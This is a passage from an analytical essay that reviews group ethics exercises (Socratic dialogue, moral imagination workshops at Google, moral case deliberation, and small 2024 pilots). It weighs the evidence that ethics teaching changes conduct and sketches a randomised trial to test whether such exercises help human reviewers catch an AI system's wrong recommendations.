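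The group first chose a "question of conscience", meaning one that facts and legislation can't answer. Theirs was "To what extent do we want a machine to track down crime?" Asking what a machine *can* do would have led to a discussion of technology or law.

In the second phase, each person described a time when they really hadn't known what to do. The method excludes invented examples. The group voted to explore a story from a legal specialist who used to work in general banking. A woman phoned because the bank had frozen her account. She had an Arabic surname and had given money to an Islamic foundation. The procedure required the employee to enter certain codes, tell her that the freeze was related to terrorism and transfer her immediately to the fraud and anti-terrorism department. Her explanation seemed plausible, and the employee felt uneasy enough to consult a manager, but the instruction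 did not change. The employee learned only later that the woman had done nothing wrong.

The others then questioned the employee, first about the facts and then about doubts and feelings. They were looking for the "hot spot", the moment of greatest moral tension, which they placed where the employee had to treat the caller as a terrorism case while believing that she was no threat. Some participants kept trying to give advice or defend automation, often in questions that began "Don't you think that...?" The facilitator interrupted them or asked them to rephrase.

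In the third phase, everyone imagined being in the employee's place and said what they would feel, think and do. One data scientist would have sympathised with the caller but accepted that the bank had to investigate, and so wouldn't have felt as bad as the employee did. Another would have lost confidence in the system and wanted to protect her from it. This data scientist also wanted to know how often something really was wrong in such cases.

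The fourth phase turned to judgement. Wilders and colleagues later condensed what people said into maxims, which are short rules that each express one point of view. Several of them pull in different directions:

| Subject | One maxim | A maxim that pulls the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | It gives an understanding of the person that machines can't reach | Keep it to a minimum, for cases where the machine is uncertain |
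| Mistakes | People's mistakes are more acceptable than a machine's | Machines judge more consistently and objectively than people |
| Scale | Large volumes make automation essential | Anyone under suspicion should have a right to human judgement |

The maxims about mistakes can both be true, since one concerns what people will accept and the other how well machines perform. The disagreement about empathy is harder to settle. A data scientist proposed using machines for the clear cases and people for the doubtful ones. A legal specialist replied that a machine may classify a case as clear because it uses so little information. If the bank's system treated donations to an Islamic foundation as strong evidence, it would have classified the woman's case as clear, and nobody would have reviewed it under the data scientist's proposal. The proposal is therefore safe only if the bank also checks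 a sample of the "clear" cases.

In the last phase, the group looked for the essence of the problem and arrived at a duty to protect human dignity. Almost anyone would have agreed with that at the start, but Wilders and colleagues say that the participants understood it better after working out what it meant for one caller.

### Did the session cultivate virtues?

Wilders and colleagues conclude that the dialogue cultivated practical wisdom, strengthened fortitude, and refined people's understanding of justice, care, honesty and responsibility. Their evidence is a record of what seven volunteers said on one occasion. Nobody assessed the participants beforehand, so they may already have held the subtle views they expressed. We also don't know whether any of them handled alerts differently afterwards, because the study had no follow-up.

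The researchers identified virtues in the discussions afterwards, using Hagendorff's list; the participants hadn't mentioned them by name. The researchers interpreted the virtues very broadly. They counted both sympathy for an individual customer and protecting the public from fraud and terrorism as care, so someone who wanted to release the woman's account and someone who wanted to keep it frozen could both be showing the same virtue. With categories this broad, the researchers would probably have found virtues in any serious discussion.

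The record is also limited. A note-taker kept minutes, with direct quotations where possible, because in the facilitator's experience recording inhibits people. That is a sensible way to get a frank discussion, but it means other researchers can't check a recording to see whether anyone changed their mind. The paper fairly describes the case as mainly an illustration of concepts and processes, though its conclusion is less modest.

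The claim about fortitude is the weakest. Disagreeing with a colleague takes some courage, but less when a facilitator has asked for disagreement. The employee in the story had already raised the problem with a manager, who changed nothing. With more courage, the employee might have objected again, but the caller needed someone with the authority to delay the transfer or change what staff had to tell her.

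The session did expose a bad procedure. It also raised the question of how many freezes were justified, which the bank's department could answer by checking a few hundred past cases. The paper mentions no plan to do so.

### Workshops inside technology companies

The bank employee knew that something was wrong. Engineers designing a product may see no moral question in it at all, or may think that it is a matter for managers and lawyers. Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2023), in *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination*, describe workshops meant to change this at Google, for teams whose software includes AI. By moral imagination they mean the ability to recognise that one's view of a situation is limited, and to think of other views that reveal new options or considerations. The workshop has four steps:

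1. **Reflection:** the team discusses which values its work expresses and where they conflict.
2. **Expansion:** facilitators present a story, written for that team, about its technology five or ten years from now. The story ends on a cliffhanger, and participants take roles and argue against one another. They also list possible harms and the people whose views they need.
3. **Evaluation:** facilitators introduce moral theories as tools for reasoning, and participants try to agree on how to resolve a particular conflict of values.
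4. **Action:** the team writes "responsibility objectives", which it can add to its product requirements or its goals.

*Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google had held more than 70 of these workshops with about 1,000 people by 2025. Each usually lasts one or two days. Teams volunteer, and the facilitators first talk to whoever asked for the workshop so that the story will fit the team's project.

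The 2026 paper is mostly about what goes wrong. It lists 24 ways a workshop can lose participants' trust, based on facilitators' notes, interviews and observation of ten workshops. Some engineers suspected the facilitators had come to judge them, and asked, "Are you going to block us for saying this?" Others deflected questions by saying something was a policy decision or a matter for the legal department. Senior engineers sometimes found the role-play silly, but one willing participant was usually enough to get the others to join in. Teams that worked well together sometimes agreed too quickly, which made their discussion thinner.

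In one workshop, a senior manager spoke first and presented the project's ethical considerations as justifications for decisions already made. He also posted his thoughts in the shared chat while everyone was supposed to be reflecting alone. Junior staff said little. The facilitators then began collecting written answers before anyone spoke, and invited junior staff by name to contribute. By the afternoon, some junior staff were challenging the manager's earlier points. This supports using private notes in moral exercises. Calling on quiet people is riskier, because in other workshops it produced only reluctant, minimal answers.

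Lange and colleagues found signs that teams kept discussing their responsibility objectives after putting them in project documents. Workshops that ended in general discussion usually showed little sign of a lasting effect. But the teams that wrote good objectives may have been more committed from the start. Documents can also go out of date. One team shelved its objectives after a corporate restructuring, but a presentation and an internal website it had made kept the discussion going.

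Facilitators encourage teams to ask whether they should pursue a project at all. None of the five episodes described in the 2026 paper ends with a team abandoning its project. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that turning a moral commitment into a manageable task can make the commitment too tame, and that the facilitators work for the same company as the participants.

The workshops' effect on products is unknown. In 2023, Lange and colleagues said they were studying the workshops' effectiveness in separate work. The 2026 paper, by an overlapping team, reports no formal evaluation of outcomes and no systematic data on whether teams carried out their objectives. All its authors worked for Google at some point during the research or writing. They rightly present their lessons as practitioners' hypotheses. The list of failures is still more credible than a list of successes would have been,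 since the people who ran the workshops had little reason to invent it.

*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) reports a smaller workshop with eight employees of one company. The company's AI governance officer, who was also the study's first author, ran the workshop, and an outside researcher helped to facilitate and took independent notes. The company's leaders set aside working time and supported the implementation work that followed, which gave the group's ideas a better chance of being put into practice. However, employees may hesitate to criticise AI governance in front of the person responsible for it.

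The scenario exercise in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, another recent proposal, puts more emphasis on the quality of arguments. The facilitator looks out for bad reasoning. One participant might argue that there is nothing to worry about if a patient trusts the doctor and the doctor says the AI system is safe. Another might say that a hospital that had to meet every requirement for medical AI might as well not use it. The first participant treats trust as evidence of safety, and the second overlooks the options between full compliance and not using AI at all. A reading round would leave both arguments unchallenged, which is another reason to follow it with questions.

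### Moral case deliberation

In moral case deliberation, health care staff discuss a moral question from their own work with a trained facilitator, usually for about 90 minutes. *Bioethics education in clinical settings* (Stolper, Molewijk and Widdershoven, 2016) explains a ten-step version, the dilemma method, using the example of a meeting about Harry, a 56-year-old man with an intellectual disability.

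Harry moved out of his sheltered home during a renovation, and staff promised he could return. A year later he was doing very well in the new place, where he worked in the garden and helped other people. In his old village he'd had little to do, and people had often made fun of him. But he kept asking when he could go back, and Marian, who supervised his care, didn't know what to tell him. Twelve care professionals and three of Harry's relatives met to discuss it. Harry didn't attend because of his disability.

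After an introduction, Marian described the moment she had felt the problem most strongly, a conversation in the garden three days earlier. With the group's help, she framed the dilemma as whether to let Harry move back or have him stay. She listed what would be bad about each option, and the others asked questions until they could imagine themselves in her position. They charted the values of everyone involved, including Harry, and suggested alternatives, such as letting him move back for one month.

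Each person then wrote which option they would choose, because of which value and *despite* which other value. They added how they would limit the damage and what they would need to act. The "despite" line is excellent because people have to admit what they are giving up. A bank employee could equally write, "I would release the account because her explanation is plausible, despite the risk that I am wrong."

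Most people thought Harry should stay. After discussing it, they concluded that he cared more about whether people keep promises than about his old home. They agreed that the caregiver who had made the promise would explain to him that it had been premature, and that they would meet again if that didn't work. Finally, they evaluated the meeting.

Stolper and colleagues regard this as a richer understanding of respect for Harry. They may be right, but the interpretation is suspiciously convenient for a group that already wanted him to stay. The group decided in his absence that his repeated request to go home was really about something else. The one-month return would have tested that interpretation. The staff of the imaginary benefits office also risked settling on a convenient interpretation when they discussed claimants who weren't present.

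The method has been studied much more than the AI workshops have. *Impact of moral case deliberation in healthcare settings* (Haan, van Gurp and colleagues, 2018) reviews 25 empirical papers. Participants often reported feeling relieved, understanding their colleagues better and noticing moral questions more readily. Others were frustrated when a meeting reached no answer, and some became less sure of their own approach, which isn't necessarily bad.

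The evidence about patients was thin and came mostly from what staff said. Of two studies with comparison groups, one in Swedish psychiatric clinics found no significant change in the staff's "ethical climate", and one in Swiss intensive care for newborns found that futile treatment ended sooner. The Swiss result is more impressive because it concerns what doctors did, but it was an improvement only if they were right that the treatment was futile.

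De Snoo-Trimp, van Gurp and Molewijk (2022), in *Conceptualizing the impact of moral case deliberation*, looked at what happened after eight meetings in a Dutch organisation for people with intellectual disabilities or brain injuries. They interviewed 22 professionals, mostly two to seven months later. Many said they had become more aware of moral questions and worked better with colleagues and clients' relatives. The professionals disagreed about whether clients were better off, including some who had attended the same meeting.

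Some meetings had bad effects. A client who attended on behalf of his partner thought a joke about calling in a cleaning crew was serious. The misunderstanding caused both of them lasting stress, and staff had to work hard to regain their trust. Other participants left full of hope and were disappointed when nothing happened. The facilitators couldn't agree on whether it was their job to follow up.

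The trial closest to AI oversight involved people whose job is to oversee others. In *Evaluation of moral case deliberation at the Dutch Health Care Inspectorate*, Seekles, Widdershoven and colleagues (2016) followed nine volunteers from among the inspectors and reporting-centre staff through eight monthly 90-minute meetings. In one case they discussed, an organisation had dismissed a professional who was under investigation for sexual intimidation. An inspector happened to hear that he had applied for a job elsewhere, and wondered whether to warn the new employer.

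The participants rated the meetings 8 out of 10 on average. By the end, all nine thought it important to see difficult situations from different perspectives, but only three said they experienced this to a high or fairly high degree in their daily work. Eight said they and their colleagues had become more aware of recurring moral problems, compared with three halfway through. Seekles and colleagues report in one place that participants intended to change how they worked and in another that they had changed, but the evidence better supports the first claim. Even the encouraging figures are only suggestive, because there were just nine participants, all volunteers, and the researchers ran the meetings themselves.

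### Which method for which work?

The methods differ in four choices that an organisation can make separately:

| Method | Case | Agreement | Sessions | Who acts on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral exercise (2024 format) | A real or invented AI system | Ranks shared ideas, with some room for isolated ones | One in each pilot, though its designers want regular practice | The procedure doesn't assign anyone |
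| Socratic Dialogue at the bank | A participant's own experience | Keeps disagreement, then looks for a shared essence | One | Nobody |
| Moral imagination | An invented future for the team's own product | Seeks consensus after argument | One workshop, with follow-up where possible | The team, through its project goals |
| Moral case deliberation | A participant's own experience | Optional | One or a series | Depends on the plan made at the end |

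**A lived or a constructed case.** Lived cases suit people who review individual outputs, because the group can question someone who was there and can't easily retreat into generalities. But the cases people remember are a biased sample. The woman phoned the bank because it had wrongly frozen her account, whereas a money launderer whom the system missed would have had no reason to phone. A department that discussed only its own experiences would hear a lot about false alarms and very little about missed crimes, and might become too reluctant to act on good warnings. To correct for this, it should also discuss missed cases from its files.

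Developers often need invented cases because nobody has used their system yet. People preparing for a rare disaster need them too. It is hard to make such a case both surprising and believable. The Google facilitators found that stories set further in the future seemed less relevant to a team's daily decisions.

**Agreement or disagreement.** A team needs to agree when it writes a rule that applies to everyone. The bank can't let each employee decide whether to mention terrorism to a customer. Inspectors also need some consistency, and Seekles and colleagues cite research that found large variation in inspectors' judgements. They suggest deliberation could reduce this variation by making people's reasoning explicit. An inspectorate could test this by having inspectors independently rate the same files before and after a series of meetings.

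Preserving disagreement is better when a team is looking for risks in a new system, since a lone concern like Nadia's may be the one that matters. The same is true where the law requires two people to confirm a biometric match, because the second check adds much less if both reviewers have learned to notice and miss the same things.

**One session or several.** One long session can be enough for a single decision, such as whether to launch a product or what to tell customers, but the timing matters. *Navigating Ethical Challenges in CAR-T Treatment*, a paper on a cancer therapy, explains that moral case deliberation before a decision can help staff provide good care. Deliberation afterwards can relieve lingering doubts and guide staff in similar situations. The bank's dialogue came too late to help the caller, but it could have helped the next caller.

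People who check outputs every day have more reason to meet regularly, because their habits form every day too. The time required is manageable, since the inspectors' eight meetings took 12 hours per person, less than a two-day workshop. But each meeting had time for only one of the nine cases participants were asked to bring, and the participants still felt rushed. An organisation could discuss one case fully and have someone briefly check the rest for urgent problems.

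An exercise needs someone who can act on its result. A development team can often act on its own conclusions, so Google's practice of writing them into project goals suits it. Staff who only operate a system usually can't, so they need a manager who has to answer their proposals by a fixed date, as at the benefits office. Compliance staff can then check whether any promised change happened.

Assigning someone to act can make people more guarded. The engineers, for example, feared having their work blocked. If the purpose is to let staff talk about a distressing case, it may be better to promise that nothing will follow unless they ask. But the bank's staff had found a procedure that could still harm customers, so they needed someone who could rewrite the script for the next call.

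## Is there evidence that such exercises improve people's judgement or conduct?

Nobody has yet tested whether moral exercises make people better at overseeing AI systems. The only direct evidence comes from the three pilots of 2024, which had 48 participants in total. Studies of ethics teaching in general are much larger, and some have encouraging results, but few record what people do afterwards.

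### The three pilots

The first pilot took place on 2 July 2024 at the Milan offices of a company that sells digital services, such as marketing and data analytics, and employs more than 1,000 people. Thirteen staff, including project managers and programmers, spent four hours on an AI assistant the company was building to answer employees' questions about its policies, projects and teams. The company planned to give the assistant to all employees if a one-month trial went well.

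Participants named technical risks, such as the assistant relying on an out-of-date copy of a document or becoming more biased if only a small group used it regularly. They also saw a risk that people might talk to one another less, rely less on their own ideas, or, if the company was monitoring them, avoid asking the assistant questions that could look stupid. The multidisciplinary committee to monitor quality had the strongest support. Participants also wanted the company to tell users plainly what the assistant could do, let them control access to their own data, and record what had gone wrong in past projects as well as what had gone well.

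Crafa and Scantamburlo say the company used a report of these results when it developed the assistant further. This is the most practical benefit of the pilots, but we don't know which recommendations the company adopted, or whether its developers would have thought of them anyway.

The second pilot was a 90-minute session later that month at a research workshop in Germany. Its 20 participants came from computer science, design, law, social science and philosophy, and considered a fictional university that was introducing an AI tutor. Their concerns included accessibility, privacy, students' autonomy and whether using the tutor would be voluntary. They recommended consulting the people the tutor would affect, especially students with disabilities, and setting up a committee of students and teachers to assess it regularly. They also wanted it to complement ordinary teaching, not replace it.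 Four or five participants were interested in running the exercise themselves, and the session led to the third pilot.

That pilot took place at a German university on 13 December 2024, in a course on trustworthy AI. Fifteen students from computing-related fields had attended an online seminar about moral exercises a few days earlier. They spent 90 minutes considering a chatbot that would offer students academic guidance, career advice and emotional support. They recommended strong data protection and transparency, and thought the chatbot should be only a first point of contact, not a substitute for a person. One student said they would have put sustainability first if working alone, whereas the group concentrated on shared concerns such as privacy. Working as a group therefore affected the outcome, but it may have pushed aside a good point.

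Ratings are available only from the company, where participants filled in an anonymous questionnaire at the end:

| What participants rated | Mean score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| How comfortable they felt | 4.8 |
| How far the exercise stimulated ethical reflection | 4.2 |
| How useful the activity and its recommendations were | 4.8 |
| Whether practising one's moral abilities is useful in their profession | 5.0 |

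A mean of 5 implies that everyone who answered gave the top mark. Ethical reflection, the item closest to the purpose of the exercise, scored lowest, though 4.2 is still high. The written comments were also positive, and one person's only suggestion was to add an aperitif at the end.

### What the pilots can't show

The ratings are good evidence that employees will take part in a moral exercise and enjoy it, which matters because a company could not hold regular sessions that its staff hated. The completed worksheets add to this evidence, since most participants made the effort to record what everyone else had read out.

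But Crafa and Scantamburlo also list "enhanced moral reasoning" among the outcomes. They have no measurement of the thirteen employees' reasoning from before the sessions, so we can't tell whether it improved. There was no comparison group either, so an ordinary four-hour meeting about the assistant might have produced the same list of risks. Nobody contacted the participants again to see how they worked afterwards, so we don't know whether any effect lasted.

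Crafa and Scantamburlo moderated all three sessions and then analysed the results. Even careful researchers in this position are likely to notice signs of engagement more readily than signs of boredom, and participants may be kinder to people they have just spent the afternoon with. The paper's discussion is also inconsistent with its description of the pilots. In the discussion, Crafa and Scantamburlo credit the "process of elaborating insights" in the second and third pilots with helping groups to identify agreement, disagreement and gaps, but both pilots left out the final step, "insights elaboration". The students and researchers may have identified these things through the reading rounds instead.

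The most important limitation is that all the participants assessed the design of a system, and none had to find errors in its output. An employee could become much better at naming the risks of an AI assistant without getting any better at spotting the one wrong answer in fifty. The pilots are more relevant to developers, who make decisions about design, but nobody checked whether the risks participants named were the ones that later caused trouble.

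### Evidence from ethics teaching

The best evidence that ethics teaching can work comes from randomised controlled trials, in which researchers decide by chance who gets the teaching. Basarkod, Cahill and colleagues (2024), in *Education is Effective in Improving Students’ Ethical and Moral Outcomes*, reviewed 66 such trials with 9,978 students, from primary school to university. They combined results on moral sensitivity (noticing a moral problem), judgement, motivation and character. In the 45 trials that allowed a comparison with a control group, the students who had the teaching scored 0.54 standard deviations higher on average. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student in the ethics group did better than about 71% of the control group.

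This is a substantial effect. The team has since enlarged the review to 92 trials and 12,693 students, its members write in an article for The Ethics Centre, an Australian non-profit. According to CathNews, they found that classes with student discussions improved moral outcomes, but found no clear evidence that lectures or readings alone did.

The trials' finding about discussion is encouraging for moral exercises, but it supports the small groups, where open discussion happens, better than the reading rounds. The second and third pilots dropped the small groups and kept the reading rounds.

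Results for working adults are less consistent. *A meta-analytic investigation of business ethics instruction* combined results from 25 programmes and found that they had minimal impact on people's ethical perceptions, behaviour or awareness. A more recent analysis, *What is working, what is not, and what we need to know*, found that focused workshops for professionals were especially effective, and a moral exercise at a company fits that description. But the analysis also found considerable problems with many of the measures used, so some programmes may look effective only because their tests were lenient.

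Many evaluations are also badly designed, and the pilots are fairly typical in this respect. *Effectiveness of medical ethics education* reviewed 26 studies of medical students and doctors. Eleven had a control group and five described random assignment, but only one had a control group and also tested people before the teaching, after it and again later. *Análisis de las condiciones y estrategias didácticas de evaluación*, a Spanish review of how researchers assess ethical learning, found that 85% of studies had no control group and 66% did not test people both before and after.

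Ethics teaching for computing students has often been evaluated in a similar way. Harvard's programme places short ethics modules, taught with philosophers, inside ordinary computer science courses. *Embedded EthiCS* (2018) reports that in the pilot, more than 80% of students in every course agreed that the sessions were interesting. That helps a university decide whether to continue, but a student who finds a session on privacy interesting may still go on to write software that collects too much data. Northeastern University chose a more demanding outcome for its modules. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022) describes a study designed to test their effect on attitudes that the team considered central to building technology ethically. Such attitudes matter more than interest, but measuring them does not show whether students' conduct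 improves.

The subject is growing but has no settled method yet. *Ethics in AI for Higher Education* (2026) found 25 studies from 2021 to May 2025 in which students were explicitly taught AI ethics, mostly through whole courses. Peris and Scantamburlo note that there is still no agreement on what training in human oversight should contain.

### Does learning ethics change what people do?

If thinking about ethics made people behave better, professional ethicists should behave better than most. The American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and others have tested this in many ways, and ethicists seem to behave no better than other people of similar social background. For example, philosophy professors are much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is morally bad, but report eating it at about the same rate. These comparisons are discouraging, but they are not experiments.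 Perhaps some ethicists took up the subject because they found it hard to behave well, and would have behaved worse without it.

Evidence about students was scarce for a long time. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel (2013) looked for direct evidence and discussed two laboratory studies of honesty and two studies of donations to student charities. They suggested that ethics classes had no overall effect, but he thought there was too little research to draw a firm conclusion.

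Schwitzgebel then helped run a much better test with Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, a philosopher famous for his arguments against eating meat. Cokelet and Singer predicted that students who discussed those arguments would buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel predicted no detectable difference.

*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) describes the experiment, which involved 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at a Californian university. For one week, about half the discussion classes covered the ethics of eating meat and the rest covered charitable giving. Students read one article, could also watch a video, and had a single 50-minute discussion. The researchers later obtained receipts for 13,642 campus food purchases by 495 of the students. They concentrated on purchases of at least $4.99, to exclude small snacks and drinks.

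Before the classes, 52% of these purchases contained meat in both groups. Afterwards, contrary to Schwitzgebel's prediction, the figure fell to 45% among students who had discussed meat and stayed at 52% in the control group. The students' opinions had changed too. Of those who had discussed meat, 43% agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the control group.

The experiment has some weaknesses:

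- Teaching assistants chose which topic to teach, and all those who taught the ethics of eating meat were vegetarians who knew what the study was about.
- The researchers managed to sort students into classes almost at random in only one of the two terms.
- In a separate test, students received a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant. Only a third of them used it, and 10% of the users in each group bought a meal without meat or fish.
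- The receipts cover only food bought on campus, over about seven weeks in spring and twelve in autumn, so they don't show what students ate elsewhere.

In the charity classes, students who had read an argument against spending money on luxuries were less likely than the others to say they planned to avoid such spending. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that the students may have reacted against the challenge, or realised how much they would have to give up. Anyone designing an ethics session should allow for the possibility that it will backfire.

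Later experiments also found that students bought less meat. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2021) extended the study to 730 more students, half of whom also saw a video with footage from factory farms. In a randomised trial by other researchers, students heard a 50-minute lecture about food, climate and health. The researchers analysed 49,301 meal purchases, so the result does not depend on students' own accounts of their diets (The Vegan Society, *Eating to Save the Planet*).

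People's intentions can be a poor guide to what they will do. Mathur, Peacock and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat*, tested a 20-minute film in three randomised experiments. Even very large changes in what viewers intended to eat did not change what they ate. If the Milan employees had promised on the questionnaire to check the assistant's answers more carefully, we would still have known little about whether they did.

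The meat experiments show that one short discussion can affect conduct for at least a few weeks. This is a point in favour of moral exercises, because many people would have assumed it was impossible. But the students faced the same simple choice several times a day, and had just read an argument for one of the options. Overseers have to notice that there is something to decide, often in a case unlike any they have discussed. Crafa and Scantamburlo also deliberately avoid recommending an answer. An exercise on one failing, such as approving refusals without opening the file, would be closer to the experiments and might be more likely to change what people do.

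### Reading a code of ethics

Employers often give staff a code of ethics, which costs much less than an afternoon's exercise. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as a lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read a short version of the ACM code and a statement that it was the backbone of the company's culture. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

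Everyone then decided what to do in 11 short scenarios, mostly based on dilemmas that developers had described online. In one scenario, they could copy code to a personal hard drive to continue working at home, or stay late at the office. There was no statistically significant difference between the groups in any scenario, among either the students or the professionals.

The study shows that giving people a code of ethics is unlikely to change their decisions greatly, but it was too small to rule out a moderate effect. With 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 27 percentage points or more, assuming about half the control group would choose a given option. The control group had also read that the company took ethics seriously, so the researchers tested what the code added to that message.

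A news story may have made more difference. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run more cleanly during official tests. Twelve of the 63 students said they would write such software, and none of those twelve was among the 19 who mentioned the scandal afterwards. McNamara and colleagues suggest that linking decisions to well-known cases could help developers see the consequences. That would support using concrete cases in a moral exercise, but the researchers didn't assign anyone to hear about Volkswagen, so the difference may instead arise because students who follow such news care more about ethics.

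### Training people to check machines

Research on automation bias is closer to an overseer's work, because it studies whether people correct a machine's mistakes. But researchers have learned more about when the bias occurs than about how to train people to avoid it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI system. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort, and people with a more favourable attitude to AI were also less likely to correct them. An employer could address the first problem by making corrections easier. People's attitudes to AI are a more natural subject for a moral exercise, since some of the Milan employees badly wanted their assistant to succeed. An exercise might help such people notice how their hopes affect their judgement. The Safety Report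 mentions helping users form accurate expectations of a system and addressing the mental shortcuts they take, but only as potential remedies.

The most encouraging recent result comes from the United States Military Academy at West Point. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a group there with the general public, and found that the military group had better calibrated views of AI and was less prone to automation bias. The paper attributes this partly to training and habituation, and suggests that West Point's methods could be a model for other parts of the armed forces. This may be right, but the researchers didn't train anyone themselves. West Point is selective, so its students may have differed from the public before they arrived.

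*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people who had access to output from an AI system that was usually but not always right. It concludes that giving people meaningful help in judging such a system is difficult.

The choice of participants also matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The other four all used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Someone paid by the task has good reason to accept the machine's answer and move on, so an exercise that worked on online workers might do little for radiologists, who already have better reasons to check.

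### How could anyone measure a virtue?

Suppose a reviewer at the benefits office catches a wrong refusal the day after a moral exercise. This one good decision doesn't show that the exercise made her more attentive, because she may have been lucky or may have known that her manager was going through that day's files.

Questionnaires have a different problem, which is that people's ratings of themselves may not reflect whether they have improved. A reviewer who becomes more attentive may notice how often she skims and give herself a lower mark than before. A complacent colleague may give himself full marks both times. Crafa and Scantamburlo recognise that it is hard to express or measure the effect of an exercise on people, and would like to give overseers indicators for assessing their own progress. These might well help the overseers, but they would be weak evidence of progress for anyone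 else.

Many researchers test moral reasoning instead of behaviour, using tools such as the Defining Issues Test, which asks people to judge how important various considerations are in a dilemma. A reviewer could do very well on a written test of reasoning and still approve forty refusals without opening a file. Schwitzgebel and colleagues point out that a large 2017 review of ethics teaching in the sciences did not try to measure success by behaviour, because almost all the studies it covered had tested reasoning, attitudes or knowledge. *How Do We Know What Works?*, by Steele, Mulhearn and colleagues, criticises current ways of evaluating ethics training more generally.

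Interviews may not help much in finding out whether such exercises improve people's judgement or conduct. McNamara and colleagues began with face-to-face interviews but switched to an online questionnaire after finding that people might be uncomfortable discussing ethical decisions they had made themselves.

A better approach is to record several kinds of conduct over a long period. At the benefits office, these could include:

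| Virtue | Conduct to record | What else could explain a change |
|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | How often a reviewer opens the claimant's file before approving a refusal | Fewer claims to review that month |
| Responsibility | Whether a reviewer who corrects an error also reports it, so that others can avoid it | A simpler reporting form |
| Fortitude | Whether a reviewer maintains a sound objection after a senior colleague disagrees | A more approachable colleague |
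| Practical wisdom | Whether a reviewer makes exceptions in the cases that independent experts consider exceptional, and few others | More experience of the job |

A comparison group in the same circumstances would rule out most of the explanations in the last column. Motives are harder to identify and can only be partly tested. If reviewers keep opening files on days when they have no reason to think anyone is checking, it is more likely that they care about the claimants.

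If managers used these records to decide on promotions, staff would soon learn to open every file without reading it. The researchers should therefore keep individual results from the employer.

### An adequate trial

The pilots' designers want exercises to become a regular practice, so a fair trial would test a series of them. Suppose a national benefits agency has a hundred offices like Nadia's. Researchers could form groups of 13 reviewers and randomly assign some groups to attend one moral exercise a month for six months. The other groups would meet for the same length of time to discuss ordinary office business, so that the researchers could tell whether the exercises had helped or the reviewers had just benefited from a break and some attention. If the exercises did better than the ordinary meetings, the next trial should compare them with practice at spotting the system's errors, which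 is probably what the agency would otherwise pay for.

The main outcome would be how many wrong recommendations the reviewers catch. The researchers could mix invented claims with known answers into the normal workload before the series begins, just after it ends and six months later. Reviewers would agree in advance to unannounced tests, and no real claimant would lose money. People who had not run the exercises would analyse the results without knowing which groups had attended. The team would publish its plan before starting, so it couldn't choose the most flattering measure afterwards.

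The researchers would also have to count how often reviewers overrode correct recommendations, because reviewers who had merely become more willing to intervene would catch more errors too.

**How many people would it take?** Suppose reviewers normally catch 50% of the wrong recommendations, and the agency would consider the exercise worthwhile if it raised this to 60%. Even if the exercise really had this effect, a small trial could easily miss it by chance. Power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers often aim for 80%, while accepting a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. With those standards, the number of independent judgements needed in each arm of the trial is approximately

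(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 384.

The first two numbers come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. A slightly more exact formula gives about 390. With 13 people in each arm and one judgement per person, the trial could reliably show an effect only if the detection rate rose from 50% to nearly 100%.

Judgements are independent when knowing one does not help predict another. The judgements of people who attend the same session are unlikely to be independent, because they discuss the same case with one another and share a moderator. In the meat experiment, the proportion of students who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical ranged from 27% to 59% depending on which teaching assistant led the discussion.

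The intraclass correlation measures this similarity as the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between sessions rather than between people in the same session. It ranges from 0, when people from the same session are no more alike than people from different ones, to 1, when everyone in a session has the same result and 13 people therefore provide no more information than one.

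Even a low intraclass correlation considerably increases the sample the researchers need. With sessions of 13 people and a correlation of 0.05, they have to multiply the sample by 1 + (13 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.6, which raises it from 390 judgements per arm to about 620. If each reviewer makes one judgement, that means 48 sessions in each arm and nearly 1,250 people altogether, 26 times as many as took part in the three pilots.

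Testing each reviewer on more than one error would reduce the number of sessions needed, but only up to a point. Suppose each person reviews 20 wrong recommendations, and assume that two judgements by the same person have a correlation of 0.2. The trial would then need about 25 sessions in each arm instead of 48. Further judgements would hardly reduce this number, because they wouldn't show how much sessions differ from one another. The agency would do better to pay for more sessions than for longer tests.

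The errors also have to be about as rare as they are in real work, because people who find a mistake in every other file soon become alert. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, a reviewer has to check 400 claims to see 20 errors. At sixty claims a day, each round of testing takes about seven working days. That would be practical for a benefits agency, but not for a hospital department that sees a few unusual scans a week.

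A trial of this size would be expensive, though researchers do run randomised trials of ethics teaching with professionals. *Does a structured medical ethics education programme improve professional identity*, an entry in the public trial register ISRCTN, describes one for newly qualified doctors, which a hospital ethics committee in Zunyi, China, approved in August 2025. The trial aims to find out whether the teaching affects the doctors' professional identity, so it won't show whether patients receive better care.

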